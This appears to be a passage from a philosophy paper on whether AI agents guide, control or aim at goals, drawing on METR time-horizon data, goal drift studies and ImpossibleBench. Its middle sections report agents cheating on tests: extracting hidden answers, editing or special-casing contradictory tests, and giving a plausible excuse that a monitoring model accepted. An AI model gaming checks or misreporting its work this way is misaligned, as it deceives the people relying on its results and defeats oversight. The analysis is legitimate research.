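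The combined system may also not be unified enough to be one agent. The model coordinates most of the work, but the harness can end the run or reject a request, and other software can rewrite a message before the model reads it. Someone could also use the same harness with a different model. These facts make the system less unified than an animal, but they don't prove that it isn't an agent, since people also contain mechanisms that can override them, such as the one that keeps them breathing.

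We could learn more by switching off parts of the system, such as the retry rule in step 3. The model would then see the connection error. If it asked to run the tests again, we would know that it could make this correction and that the harness had made it first. If it gave up or started rewriting correct code, the system would depend on the rule to recover from dropped connections. Whatever the result, the harness restarted the tests in the original run.

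## Language-model agents on long tasks, and how much control they have

A coding agent can fix a failed test and still fail at a job that takes hundreds of steps. Shepherd's degree of control can measure this difference. Suppose a company gives an agent 40 bugs that its programmers would each fix in an hour, and 40 that would each take them a day. The plan is to fix the bug, and the outcome matches the plan if the program works and nothing else has broken. If the agent succeeds with 34 of the short jobs and 18 of the long ones, its degrees of control are 0.85 and 0.45, provided that a plan-state helped produce the fixes.

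### Time horizons

METR, a non-profit organisation that tests AI systems, chooses a success rate and estimates how long a task can be before an agent falls below it. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced this measure, called the time horizon. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of the tasks it completes half the time, measured by how long they would take a skilled human.

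METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. METR pays professionals to do most of the tasks, which come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and records how long they take. It then runs an agent six times on each task and fits a curve to the results. If t is the human time, h is the 50% horizon and b is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer, the curve has the form

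P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

When t equals h, this gives one half. The 80% horizon is the value of t that gives 0.8, and it is always shorter than h. The first three rows below come from Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, which takes them from METR's data file. The last row shows METR's estimates for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model that METR added in May 2026.

| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon |
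|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.9 hours | 49 minutes |
| GPT-5.2 | 5.9 hours | 66 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 12.0 hours | 70 minutes |
| Claude Mythos Preview | at least 16 hours | about 3 hours |

Mythos Preview could complete half of the tasks that take a person two working days, but it could succeed four times out of five only on tasks that take a person about three hours or less. METR warns that its tasks can't reliably measure horizons above 16 hours, because it has too few long ones. Estimates below that limit are also rough. For Opus 4.6, the 95% confidence interval runs from 5.3 to 60.6 hours.

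A time horizon measures task length by how long the tasks take people, not by how long an agent can work by itself. Agents are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. An agent with a 50% horizon may always succeed at some tasks of that length and always fail at others, rather than having an even chance at each. In METR's example, GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. For this reason, Shepherd warned against merging an agent's degrees of control into one number.

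The time a task takes people is also an uneven measure of how hard it is for a machine. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed the results of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks. Tasks that take people 30 minutes were hardly any harder for the systems than tasks that take 2 minutes, but difficulty rose steadily beyond 30 minutes. Extending a system's time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

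### When the agent cheats

Shepherd's measure also requires someone to decide what counts as a match with the plan. METR's June 2026 report on GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, shows how much can depend on that decision. METR defines cheating as improving a score by exploiting bugs in the test environment or using methods that the task forbids. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same harness. In one task, it extracted hidden source code containing the expected answer. In another, it put code into its intermediate submissions that revealed information about the hidden tests.

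| How METR treats cheating | 50% horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure, its standard method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leaves those runs out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | over 270 hours | not given |

METR doesn't consider any of these a robust measurement. Excluding the cheating runs removed all the data for several of the most informative long tasks.

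The same runs produced the highest and lowest figures, so the difference between them comes entirely from what METR counts as carrying out the plan. A run that copies the hidden answer fails if the plan is to solve the problem within the rules, but succeeds if the plan is to get a passing score by any means. The CoinRun policy's score similarly depended on whether its plan was to get the coin or to keep moving right. A customer who wants working software should prefer the 11.3-hour figure. But this figure measures how often the agent does what the customer asked, which is the agent's degree of control only if the agent had the same plan as the customer.

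### Work outside the test suite

METR's tasks are self-contained and have clear criteria for success, unlike most work. METR found that agents did worse on messier tasks, and much worse when METR judged their work as a whole instead of scoring it automatically. In November 2026 it published an update by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update adds much longer and more open-ended tasks. One asked models to design new tests for AI systems, and METR's staff found none of the designs useful.

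In *Research acceleration* (2026), OpenAI estimates that between March and October, its agents' success rate in its own research work rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. Agents succeeded by themselves in 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a training run, but in only 35% of those that involved launching one.

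In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam concludes from data like these that benchmarks greatly overstate how long a task an agent can complete in practice. But METR and OpenAI measure success in different circumstances, so both sets of figures can be correct. An amateur darts player may likewise play well at home and badly in an unfamiliar pub. Naam is right that a benchmark score is a poor guide to what an agent will do in an office, but this doesn't show that the agent lacks the control it displays on the benchmark.

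The standard of success also matters for language-model agents. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on real tasks from the research organisation Epoch AI, and none met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee. A model could fall short of that standard every time and still produce a useful draft, much as Bill seldom hits the bullseye but usually lands his darts within five inches of it.

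### How small errors add up

METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) observes that agents often seem to struggle more with stringing many actions together than with the skills each action requires. Compounding errors may explain part of this. If an agent gets each step right with probability p, and any error ruins the task, its chance of completing t steps is p^t. At 99% accuracy per step, it completes 100 steps only 37% of the time.

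Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, turn this into a formula for the number of steps, H, that an agent can complete with success rate s:

H = ln(s) / ln(p)

An agent with 99% accuracy on each step can complete tasks of about 69 steps with a 50% success rate, and one with 99.9% accuracy can complete tasks of about 693 steps at the same rate. An improvement of less than one percentage point on a test of single steps therefore lets the agent complete tasks ten times as long.

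Repairing errors has the same effect as avoiding them. Suppose the agent makes an error in 1% of steps but immediately repairs some of its errors, without making new ones in the process:

| Share of errors repaired | Completes 100 steps | Completes 1,000 steps | Steps at 50% success |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 37% | 0.004% | 69 |
| Half | 61% | 0.7% | 138 |
| 90% | 90% | 37% | 693 |
| 99% | 99% | 90% | 6,931 |

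An agent that repairs 90% of its errors gets as far on a long task as one that makes a tenth as many errors and repairs none. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* attributes the growth in time horizons mainly to greater reliability and a better ability to adapt to mistakes. Either improvement would lengthen an agent's time horizon, so a long time horizon doesn't by itself show that the agent corrects its course.

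The table treats every error that the agent doesn't repair at once as fatal. Pushing a Sokoban box into a corner is fatal, but an agent can often recover from other errors later. Suppose that at each step it has a 1% chance of going off course if it is on course, and a 10% chance of getting back if it is off course. Its chance of being on course then settles at 0.10/(0.10 + 0.01), or about 91%, and is the same after 10,000 steps as after 100. In the same way, an autopilot can hold an aircraft's altitude for hours despite gusts.

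METR's results don't fit a constant error rate very well. If errors were equally likely in every minute of work and always caused the task to fail, the 80% horizon would be ln(0.8)/ln(0.5), or about a third, of the 50% horizon. For Opus 4.6 that would be nearly four hours, but METR's estimate is 70 minutes. One likely reason is that tasks of the same length differ greatly in difficulty, as GPT-5's results suggest. An agent may fail a long task because of one step it can never do, in which case the number of steps hardly matters.

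### Errors that lead to more errors

An agent's error rate may also change during a task. Sinha and colleagues tested this with a task that required no planning, because they supplied the plan. They gave the models a list of common five-letter words, each paired with a whole number from −99 to 99. On each turn, a model received one word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. The models had to answer without reasoning first.

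Nearly all the models were almost perfect on the first turn. But even the best, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of getting through 15 turns without an error. Accuracy on individual turns also fell as the task went on, which a constant error rate can't explain.

The team considered two possible explanations, that the record had become too long for the models to handle or that errors in it were causing new ones. To separate these, they rewrote the models' earlier answers so that a chosen share were wrong. With a completely correct record, the models tested first were still less accurate at turn 100 than at the start, so length does have an effect. But their accuracy fell further as the share of errors in the record rose. Much larger models were nearly perfect at turn 100 with a correct record, but they also got worse as the share of errors rose.

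Sinha and colleagues call this self-conditioning. They suggest it comes from training models to predict the most likely next piece of text, since a record full of mistakes is likely to continue with another. In the earlier example of an agent that gets back on course 10% of the time, raising the error rate from 1% to 5% would reduce the share of time it spends on course from 91% to 67%.

Reasoning models did much better. With reasoning switched on, the accuracy of Qwen3 models stayed stable at turn 100 even when every earlier answer in the record was wrong. In a separate test, Sinha and colleagues measured how many additions a model could do in a single turn with at least 80% accuracy. GPT-5 did 2,176 and Claude 4 Sonnet did 432, while large models that answered without reasoning did no more than six. All these models date from 2025. The researchers say that doing well on such a simple task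 is necessary but not sufficient for long real-world tasks. They also found self-conditioning in more realistic tests of agents.

A model can be unaffected by its past errors without correcting them. The team read the Qwen3 models' reasoning and found that it didn't refer back to their earlier answers. Deleting earlier turns from the record also helped models that didn't reason. Similarly, someone who re-adds a column of figures from the top can get the right total without finding the mistake in her first attempt. Starting afresh is a good way to stay accurate, but by itself it is weak evidence of the readiness to correct errors that Frankfurt's account requires.

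### A simulated business and a changing goal

Running a business consists largely of simple steps with lasting effects. In *Vending-Bench* (2025), Backlund and Petersson had language-model agents operate a simulated vending machine. Each part of the job was very simple, but the agents' performance often deteriorated over long periods.

Backlund and Petersson later made a version that lasts a simulated year. *AutoVend* (2026) describes it along with tests by other researchers, in which agents run online stores or a supermarket. These tests mostly score an agent by how much money it makes. *AutoVend* points out that such results reveal little about why an agent succeeded or failed. An agent might go bankrupt because it made a series of ordering mistakes, or because it stopped trying to make a profit.

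Researchers call the second kind of failure goal drift. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025) define it in *Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents* as an agent's tendency to depart over time from the goal in its original instructions. They looked for it in agents that faced competing goals, and in agents that first had to pursue one goal as a means to another. For example, an agent told to cut a company's emissions might first have to earn the money to pay for the cuts. If its goal drifted, it might keep maximising profits after it had earned enough.

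Arike and colleagues measured drift by comparing an agent's choices with a neutral baseline. All the agents they tested tended to drift more when they had to adapt over a long period under adversarial pressure, though some kept to their goals much better than others. The team also found evidence that agents become more prone to copying patterns in the record as it gets longer. This resembles self-conditioning, except that the pattern need not contain any mistakes. If the record contains 50 profitable trades, another profitable trade is a likely continuation, whatever the original instructions were. *Inherited Goal Drift* (2026), which builds on this work, likewise holds that pressure from the context can undermine an agent's goals.

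Error accumulation and goal drift can both lower an agent's success rate at its original task, but they affect control differently. An agent that keeps miscounting its stock is losing control over the business. An agent that has drifted from cutting emissions to making money has less control over emissions, but it may still carry out every trade perfectly and have as much control over profits as before.

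### Whether the earlier steps were guided

On Frankfurt's account, an agent that runs a simulated shop well for 200 days and ruins it in the next 50 may still have been guiding the shop during the first 200. Guidance depends on what an agent is ready to correct at the time, so a later failure can't change whether it was guiding earlier. The crew of flight 447 steered round bad weather a few minutes before they lost control of the aircraft, and losing control later doesn't cast doubt on whether they guided the turn.

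But a late failure can also show that an agent was never ready to correct a certain kind of error. A driver who has fallen asleep on a straight road may stay in her lane until the first bend. Similarly, the shop's first 200 days may have gone well because the customers were regular and the deliveries arrived on time.

Researchers can investigate this more easily with a language-model agent than with a driver, because they can copy the record and run the agent again from any point. They could plant a wrong delivery date in the record at day 50, see whether the agent corrects it, and do the same at day 200. If the agent corrects the date only at day 50, it has lost an ability it had earlier. If it never corrects the date, it wasn't guiding the shop with respect to deliveries even when the shop was doing well. Sinha and colleagues' experiment was similar in that it compared the same model at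 the same turn with different records. Large models stayed almost as accurate late in a run when the record contained no errors, which suggests that the length of a run doesn't by itself make a model much less accurate.

On Shepherd's account, how much control the agent has depends on the plan. On day 30, the agent orders more drinks because the shop is running low. If it reliably keeps the shelves full, it can exercise control in placing that order. It may still have little control over keeping the shop in business for a year, though the order also serves that plan. Similarly, a hiker who gets lost in the tenth mile was controlling her steps in the first mile, but she may not have had much control over reaching the village.

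Perrier and Bennett (2025), in *Stop Acting Like Language Model Agents Are Normal Agents*, argue that an agent has to remain identifiable as the same agent over time, and that language-model agents struggle to meet this condition. The model keeps no memory between calls, its outputs vary at random, and small changes in wording can alter what it does. If nothing lasts from day 1 to day 250, then no single agent guided the shop at first and later failed to.

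This objection is strongest against a model on its own. A language-model agent has some continuity, because its weights stay the same and the record carries information from each step to the next. Perrier and Bennett reply that this continuity depends on how someone selects and summarises the record, and isn't a property of the model. That is true, but it matters more for a long plan than for a single step. The model can detect an empty shelf and order more drinks using only its current observation. To keep the shop solvent for a year, it also needs a record of what the shop owes. If the harness shortens the record and leaves out an unpaid bill, the model can't plan for that bill, however well it corrects the errors that do appear in its input.

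## A coding agent given an impossible task, and what it is aiming at

An agent that ruins a simulated shop could have kept it open by making fewer mistakes. But researchers have designed some coding tasks so that no agent can complete them honestly. When an agent keeps working on one of these, it is hard to say what the agent is aiming at.

### Looking for what isn't there

Rosenblueth and colleagues held that a system can attain a goal only if it receives signals from the goal at some point. The goal-failure objection is that people and animals often pursue things that can't send any signals. In *Teleology*, Tugby traces this objection to Taylor's 1950 rejoinder to the cyberneticists. Israel Scheffler developed it in 1959 and again in a 1963 book.

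Scheffler's example in the book is a dog trapped in a cave, pawing at the door. The dog seems to be trying to get out even if nobody ever opens the door. Tugby adds the case of scientists who search for a chemical element that doesn't exist. They can't receive feedback from the element, and they can't show plasticity by reaching it in several ways, because no route leads to it.

Some goals couldn't be achieved in any circumstances, whereas someone could have let the dog out. Suppose a teacher carelessly asks a pupil for two even numbers that add up to 7. The pupil tries 2 and 4, then 4 and 4, and keeps going. She is plainly trying to do something, although no such pair exists.

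### Tests that contradict the specification

*ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) gave coding agents tasks much like the pupil's. It took ordinary tasks from LiveCodeBench, a collection of self-contained programming problems, and SWE-bench, a collection of real bugs in large programs. It then changed the tests to contradict the written specification.

Suppose the specification implies that a function should return 4 when its input is 2. In the "one-off" version of the task, the test requires 5 instead. In the "conflicting" version, one test requires 4 and another requires 5. The table shows what an agent can achieve without changing the tests if it writes an ordinary program, one that always returns the same output for the same input.

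| Outcome | One-off version | Conflicting version |
|---|---|---|
| The program follows the specification | Possible | Possible |
| The program passes every test | Possible | Impossible |
| The program does both | Impossible | Impossible |

An agent can pass the tests in either version only by violating the specification or the instructions, for example by changing the tests or writing code that treats them as special cases. The team therefore counted every pass as cheating.

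Claude Sonnet 4 wrote the changed tests. For SWE-bench, the team kept only the tasks whose new tests rejected both the known correct repair and the unrepaired program, which left 349 tasks in each version. The team made another 103 in each version from LiveCodeBench, which has no standard solutions to check against.

The study tested eight models: four from OpenAI (GPT-4.1, GPT-5, o3 and o4-mini), three from Anthropic (Claude Sonnet 3.7, Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4.1), and Qwen3-Coder. The agents could read and edit the tests and submit up to ten times, and after each unsuccessful submission they were shown which tests had failed. The instructions told them not to change the tests, and to stop and explain if a test contradicted the specification.

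GPT-5 passed 76% of the one-off SWE-bench tasks and 54% of the conflicting ones, but only 2.9% of the one-off LiveCodeBench tasks. Claude Opus 4.1 passed 50% of the conflicting SWE-bench tasks, and o3 passed 49%. More capable models generally cheated more, although the newer Claude models cheated less than Claude Sonnet 3.7. All eight models are now old, but METR found in 2026 that GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more than any other public model it had tested, which suggests that the problem persists.

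A low cheating rate doesn't prove that a model follows the specification, since a model that writes nothing also scores 0%. But incompetence doesn't explain the high rates. The easier a task was in its original form, the more often the agents cheated on the impossible version. Zhong and colleagues suggest this may be because even cheating on a hard task requires some understanding of the program.

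### What changed the rates

The team also varied the instructions and the harness. These results are for the conflicting SWE-bench tasks:

| Change | Model | Rate before | Rate after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stricter instructions | GPT-5 | 66% | 54% |
| Stricter instructions | Claude Opus 4.1 | 55% | 50% |
| An option to end the task by asking for human help | GPT-5 | 54% | 9% |
| An option to end the task by asking for human help | o3 | 49% | 12% |
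| Several submissions instead of one | Average of all models | 33% | 38% |

The option to ask for help made much less difference to Claude Opus 4.1.

Instructions mattered far more on the conflicting LiveCodeBench tasks, where stricter wording cut GPT-5's cheating rate from 92% to 1%. GPT-5 and o3 cheated more than 85% of the time when told to follow the specification and pass all the tests, and even when the prompt left out the demand to pass them. Under the strictest prompt, which told models to stop if they found a flawed test rather than tailor their code to it, o3 still cheated 33% of the time.

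Hiding the tests reduced cheating to almost nothing, but also made the agents worse at the original tasks. This result is weak evidence of what the agents were aiming at, because an agent can't easily tailor its code to tests it can't see. Making the tests read-only reduced cheating most in models such as Claude Opus 4.1, which cheated mainly by editing them.

### Feedback without a reachable goal

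Suppose an agent faces eight tests, two of which contradict each other. Its first program fails five tests, its second fails three and its third fails one. No ordinary program can do better, but the agent keeps trying. If it is aiming at a program that honestly passes all eight, it is aiming at something that can't exist and so can't send it signals.

A defender of cybernetic teleology can reply that feedback doesn't have to come from the goal. A thermostat measures the temperature of a cold room, not of the warm room it will eventually produce. The agent likewise learns how many tests its program has failed, and so how far it is from zero failures, whether or not it can ever get there. Similarly, the pupil can tell that 6 and 8 are each only 1 away from 7.

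I think this reply answers the demand for signals from the goal, but it assumes that zero failures is the goal. Taylor suggested that one could describe negative feedback without mentioning a goal, as the effects of a thing's behaviour acting back on the thing to oppose whatever it is doing. A failed test does this to a coding agent, but opposition alone doesn't determine what the agent should do instead. It might repair the program, change the test or give up.

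### If the circumstances were different

One way to identify a system's goal is to ask what it would do in other circumstances. On this view, the dog counts as trying to leave the cave because it would go out if someone opened the door.

Tugby discusses an objection to this reply from the philosopher Lowell Nissen. Suppose the dog is trying to get out, but it is freezing outside. If someone opened the door, the dog would feel the cold on its nose and decide to stay in. We could say instead that it would leave unless its goal changed, but then we are using the idea of a goal to explain what a goal is. Saying that it would leave in ideal conditions has the same problem, since we need to know the dog's goal to know which conditions are ideal.

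An impossible goal is a bigger problem for this reply than one that is merely absent. In *Cognitive ethology*, Bennett bases explanations by goals on the generalization that, roughly, whenever an animal can do something that would soon bring about a goal G, it does it. An animal whose goal is eating will kill or climb when doing so would get it food. The dog at the closed door can fit this pattern, because on other occasions it can get out and does.

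Suppose G is a program that follows the specification and passes tests that contradict it. No action would bring about G, so the agent can't miss an opportunity to do so. The generalization is therefore true of the agent, but also of the dog and of a doorstop. If we also require the system to have had some real opportunities and taken them, then nothing has G as its goal. The same requirement implies that the pupil can't be looking for two even numbers that add up to 7.

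A defender could attribute a broader goal to the agents, such as writing programs that pass their tests. The agents have many opportunities to do that, and on the original tasks they often do. Similarly, the pupil could find two even numbers that add up to 8, but she found 4 and 4 and rejected them. Her success with possible sums is evidence that she can add, and perhaps that she does what teachers ask, but we can't infer from it which sum she wants now.

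Tugby suggests that facts about what a system would do can be evidence of its goal without constituting that goal. If so, researchers can still learn about an agent's goal by changing its circumstances, even though this reply fails as a definition.

### A goal that the system represents

The pupil's case is easier to explain if she represents her goal. She understands "even", "add" and "7", so she can combine them into a description that no pair of numbers satisfies. Frederick Adams, whom Tugby discusses, proposed that feedback systems compare their situation with an internal representation of the target. In a thermostat, the position of the dial might represent the target temperature.

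The biologist Ernst Mayr proposed something similar. In his view, as Okasha (2022) describes it in *Goal Attributions in Biology*, an evolved program guides a goal-directed process and encodes its endpoint. The program exists before the process starts, so the future doesn't have to cause the present. Ernest Nagel objected that we can't observe such programs and must therefore recognise goals in some other way. Okasha replies, correctly, that how we recognise a goal-directed process is a different question from what makes it goal-directed.

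Tugby's more serious worry is that a state representing something that doesn't exist seems to need intentionality, the property of being about something. It is hard to believe that a thermostat has this property, except metaphorically. Intentionality might also need explaining in terms of purpose, and then using it to explain purpose would be circular.

The metaphor is less of a stretch for a coding agent, because its record contains a written description of the task. But a user wrote that description, and it gives the agent a goal only if the model uses it to decide what to do. The experiments with different prompts show that the model does use it, since changing a few sentences nearly eliminated GPT-5's cheating on one set of tasks.

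But the record contains both the specification and the tests, regardless of whether the agent obeys the specification or games the tests. A representation of an impossible combination can explain how an agent could aim at it, but not whether this agent does. The agent might be aiming only to meet the specification or only to pass the tests. To find out, researchers would have to intervene on the model's internal states, as they did with the Sokoban network's routes. Zhong and colleagues studied what the agents did and wrote, but not their internal activity.

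### What training selected for

A theory of goals could also appeal to the past. Barandiaran and Rama, in *Sensorimotor teleology and goal-directedness*, summarise the view that a trait's function is given by the effects it had during natural selection, so a trait that fails now can still have that function. Similarly, if training rewarded a coding model for getting programs to pass their tests, one could say that the function of its habit of repairing code is to get programs to pass, even when the task is impossible.

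This explains well why an agent might keep trying, because persistence often works on tasks that have a solution. But a behaviour's function may differ from its goal. Okasha discusses Larry Wright's example of plankton that move up and down in the water during the day. Experiments with artificial light show that they are keeping the light around them roughly constant. Wright thought the function was to maintain their oxygen supply, whereas Okasha thinks avoiding predators is more likely. On either view, the function differs from the goal of keeping the light constant.

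In the same way, a company may want correct programs and reward a model for passing tests because correct programs usually pass. The model repairs the program, the program works, the tests pass, and training reinforces what the model did. Okasha points out that picking one link in such a chain as "the" function is partly a matter of convention. The training history is more informative if some of these effects sometimes occurred without the others. If training also rewarded the model for passing by gaming the tests, that would be evidence that the selected effect was passing tests rather than writing correct programs.

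Even a full training history wouldn't settle what the agent is aiming at on a particular occasion. GPT-5 had the same training when it cheated on 92% of the tasks as when it cheated on 1%. A defender could plausibly reply that training selected it for following instructions, and that the instructions differed. But then we have to look at the instructions and the agent's response to them to learn its present goal.

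### Failing at one goal or succeeding at another

An agent that games the tests has failed by the researchers' standard. Under the strict instructions, it could have succeeded at its assigned task by stopping and explaining the contradiction. So the assignment was possible, even though it was impossible to follow the specification and pass every test.

The gaming agent didn't necessarily succeed at another goal, just as someone who knocks over a vase hasn't succeeded at breaking it unless she meant to. The agent may have been aiming at a pass all along and used honest code only because that usually works. It may have tried to follow the specification and then changed its goal after a failure, as the dog did when it felt the cold. Or it may have misunderstood the task and taken the faulty test as a better guide to what the user wanted.

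In one example from Zhong and colleagues, the task was to replace two outdated names for database settings with newer ones. The changed test required the program to prefer the old name when both were present. Claude Opus 4.1 wrote code that did this and defended it as "backward compatibility", meaning older programs would still work. The researchers say it is unclear whether the model invented this as an excuse or had misunderstood the task. A second model checking for cheating accepted the explanation. Such checkers detected only 42–65% of the cheating on the SWE-bench tasks, so reading an agent's explanations isn't a reliable way to learn its goal.

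The option to ask for human help provides better evidence. An agent that cared only about passing the tests would have no reason to take it, because the tests would still be failing when the task ended. With this option, GPT-5's rate of gaming the tests fell from 54% to 9%, so passing them probably wasn't its overriding goal in most of the tasks it would otherwise have gamed. Without the option, the harness kept returning failed submissions even though the instructions had told the agent to stop, so much of the gaming may have happened because the agent had no accepted way to finish.

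However, the message describing the option to stop also told the agents to use it if they found errors in the task, which may have reminded them to look for errors. Researchers could separate the two effects by giving some agents the reminder without the option.

Researchers could also copy an agent's record up to the point just before it games a test, then rerun the agent from there with one change. In some runs, they could tell it which test is wrong. If it then followed the specification, it had probably misunderstood the task the first time. In other runs, they could tell it that a person will judge the program against the specification and ignore the tests. An agent that games tests only to get its work accepted should then stop, while one for which passing is itself the goal should continue. If the results varied with the wording of the instructions, as GPT-5's cheating did, it would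 be a mistake to attribute one fixed goal to the model across all its runs.

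## Where the theories agree and differ across the cases

There are nine cases if we count the harness's automatic retries separately from the model's own repairs, and the last is the coding agent with an impossible task. In the table, "partly met" means the evidence satisfies some but not all of a criterion's conditions. "Disputed" means philosophers could agree on how the system works and still give different verdicts.

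| Case | Feedback | Guidance | Control | Selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thermostat | Met | Not met | Disputed | Not met |
| Aircraft on autopilot, with its crew | Met | Disputed | Met | Met |
| Robot hand | Met | Disputed | Disputed | Partly met |
| CoinRun policy | Disputed | Disputed | Disputed | Partly met |
| Sokoban network | Met | Disputed | Partly met | Partly met |
| Coding agent: the harness's retries | Met | Not met | Disputed | Not met |
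| Coding agent: the model's own repairs | Met | Disputed | Partly met | Disputed |
| Language-model agent on a long task | Met | Disputed | Partly met | Disputed |
| Coding agent with an impossible task | Disputed | Disputed | Disputed | Disputed |

The theories agree most about feedback. They disagree about the CoinRun policy because "keep moving right" has no end point to measure distance from, and they disagree about the impossible task because no program could satisfy both the specification and the tests.

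### Why the verdicts differ

The dispute over whether an agent must actually intervene applies to the coding agent as well as the autopilot's crew. Suppose the coding agent's first edit passes every test, and reruns with planted errors show that it would have repaired a mistake. Frankfurt could take this as evidence that the agent was guiding the successful run too, but his critics could accept the rerun results and still say that the agent corrected nothing in the successful run.

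Most disputes about control concern whether a plan must be represented. The thermostat and the robot hand reliably correct certain errors. Di Nucci counts this as control, but Shepherd also requires a plan-state. Shepherd's verdict on the hand could change if researchers found a plan-state in its memory, but his verdict on the thermostat is settled because we already know everything inside it. For the CoinRun policy and the impossible task, the verdict also depends on which plan we measure success against.

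The autopilot's result under selection depends on what we count as the whole system. It is "met" with the crew included, but would be "not met" without them, because fixed rules link each error to a response. List (2025), in *Can AI systems have free will?*, says that free will in an AI would belong to the entire system and not to the computer that runs it, just as a person has free will and her brain doesn't. This excludes the hardware but leaves open whether a coding agent includes its harness.

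In all the cases with trained networks, the verdict on guidance also depends on whether training history matters, as it does on Butlin's account but not on Frankfurt's.

### The self-maintenance objection

None of the four criteria requires a system to keep itself in existence. Barandiaran and Almendros (2024), in *Transforming Agency*, think that agency depends on this. They give three conditions, each necessary and together sufficient:

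- **Individuality.** The system produces or at least sustains itself, and so separates itself from its surroundings.
- **Normativity.** What the system needs in order to continue determines what is good or bad for it.
- **Interactional asymmetry.** The system regulates its own dealings with its surroundings according to those norms.

Their main example is a bacterium that swims towards sugar. Its metabolism makes its membrane and the rest of its chemical machinery. Sugar is good for the bacterium because this machinery needs it, whatever an observer might think. The bacterium also does the swimming itself, whereas a patient whose nurse turns him over in bed benefits from a movement he doesn't make.

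Barandiaran and Almendros conclude that ChatGPT fails the first two conditions. People built it and keep it running, its goals come from a training process that they set up, and it doesn't risk falling apart if it answers badly. On the third condition, Barandiaran and Almendros say that a model mostly reacts to prompts, but they concede that it becomes more of a source of what happens when a harness feeds its outputs back to it.

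This theory has an advantage over Frankfurt's, which needs a way to distinguish the agent's own corrections from those made by a mechanism inside it. A bacterium makes its own boundary, so we don't have to choose one. Barandiaran and Almendros point out that with a language model, it is hard even to say whether the system is the text being processed, the operations that process it or the hardware.

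A guidance theorist can reply that self-maintenance doesn't seem necessary for guiding a movement. A woman kept alive by a ventilator and dialysis still guides her hand when she writes a note. Barandiaran and Almendros can answer this objection because they think norms can also come from a self-sustaining network of habits. For example, one of the two struggles to write well because he identifies as a philosopher, and he remains one by writing. The woman on the ventilator also has such habits.

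The trained systems also do badly on this version. Repeating an action doesn't strengthen a habit in a policy whose weights are fixed. The better reply is that a person's habits explain where her goals come from, but not whether she is steering towards them now. If a hypnotist gave her the goal of crossing the room, she could still guide her steps round the furniture.

### Whether sampling is choosing

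Keshet (2026), in *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing*, starts from moral responsibility. His argument has five steps:

1. Moral responsibility requires an agent that can make commitments.
2. Such an agent must have intrinsic intentionality and be able to take its actions as its own.
3. Agency of this kind is the free will that matters for responsibility.
4. Language models built on the transformer, the usual design, have neither of the capacities in step 2.
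5. So they are not appropriate subjects of moral responsibility.

A state has intrinsic intentionality if it is about something for the system itself. A thermometer's reading of 22°C has only derived intentionality, because it is about the temperature only for the people who use the thermometer. If the reading is wrong, the thermometer is faulty but has not made a mistake.

The title refers to how a model produces text. At each point it gives every possible next piece of text a score, and a formula turns the scores into probabilities:

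P(piece i) = e^(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ e^(zⱼ/T)

Here zᵢ is the score of piece i, and T is the temperature, which sets how much the output varies. Software then draws one piece at random according to these probabilities. Suppose a model is generating the value that the shop's rating function should return for a product without reviews. It gives "0" a score of 2, "None" a score of 1 and a third option a score of 0. At a temperature of 1, the probabilities are 67%, 24% and 9%. At 0.5, the probability of "0" rises to 87%.

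Keshet is right that this draw isn't a choice, since randomness makes an output less predictable without making anyone its author. But the draw isn't essential, because the software can always take the piece with the highest score instead. A better place to look for selection is how the model arrives at the scores. Suppose the harness adds the failed test to the record, and the score for "None" rises from 1 to 5. At a temperature of 1, its probability is now 95%. The test result has changed which answer scores highest before any draw takes place.

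Keshet would still call this statistical selection. He says the same of reasoning models that write out several solutions and pick one, because, he argues, the models don't recognise reasons as reasons. One could reply, drawing on List's discussion, that we can describe a person's brain entirely in terms of neurons without showing that she never acts for reasons. Likewise, describing a model in terms of probabilities doesn't by itself rule out a description in terms of reasons, although it doesn't establish one either.

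The guidance theorist's best reply is that Keshet's conclusion is about responsibility rather than guidance. A spider makes no commitments and deserves no blame, yet Frankfurt thinks it guides its legs. If he is right, a language model could guide its repairs without being responsible for them.

Step 4 is a greater threat to Shepherd's kind of control, because a plan-state has to represent something. If a model's states represent things only to the people who interpret them, perhaps no plan belongs to the model. A control theorist can answer that a thermometer's reading usually has no effect until someone reads it, whereas the routes in the Sokoban network's memory direct how it moves the boxes even if nobody reads them. This shows that the network uses the routes, but not that they represent anything for the network itself.

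### Responding to reasons

*Guidance control and the anti-akrasia chip* (Ovenden, 2018) sets out the two requirements of guidance control, Fischer and Ravizza's condition for moral responsibility. The mechanism behind an action must be "moderately reasons-responsive", and the agent must take responsibility for that mechanism, which means seeing herself as the agent of the behaviour it produces.

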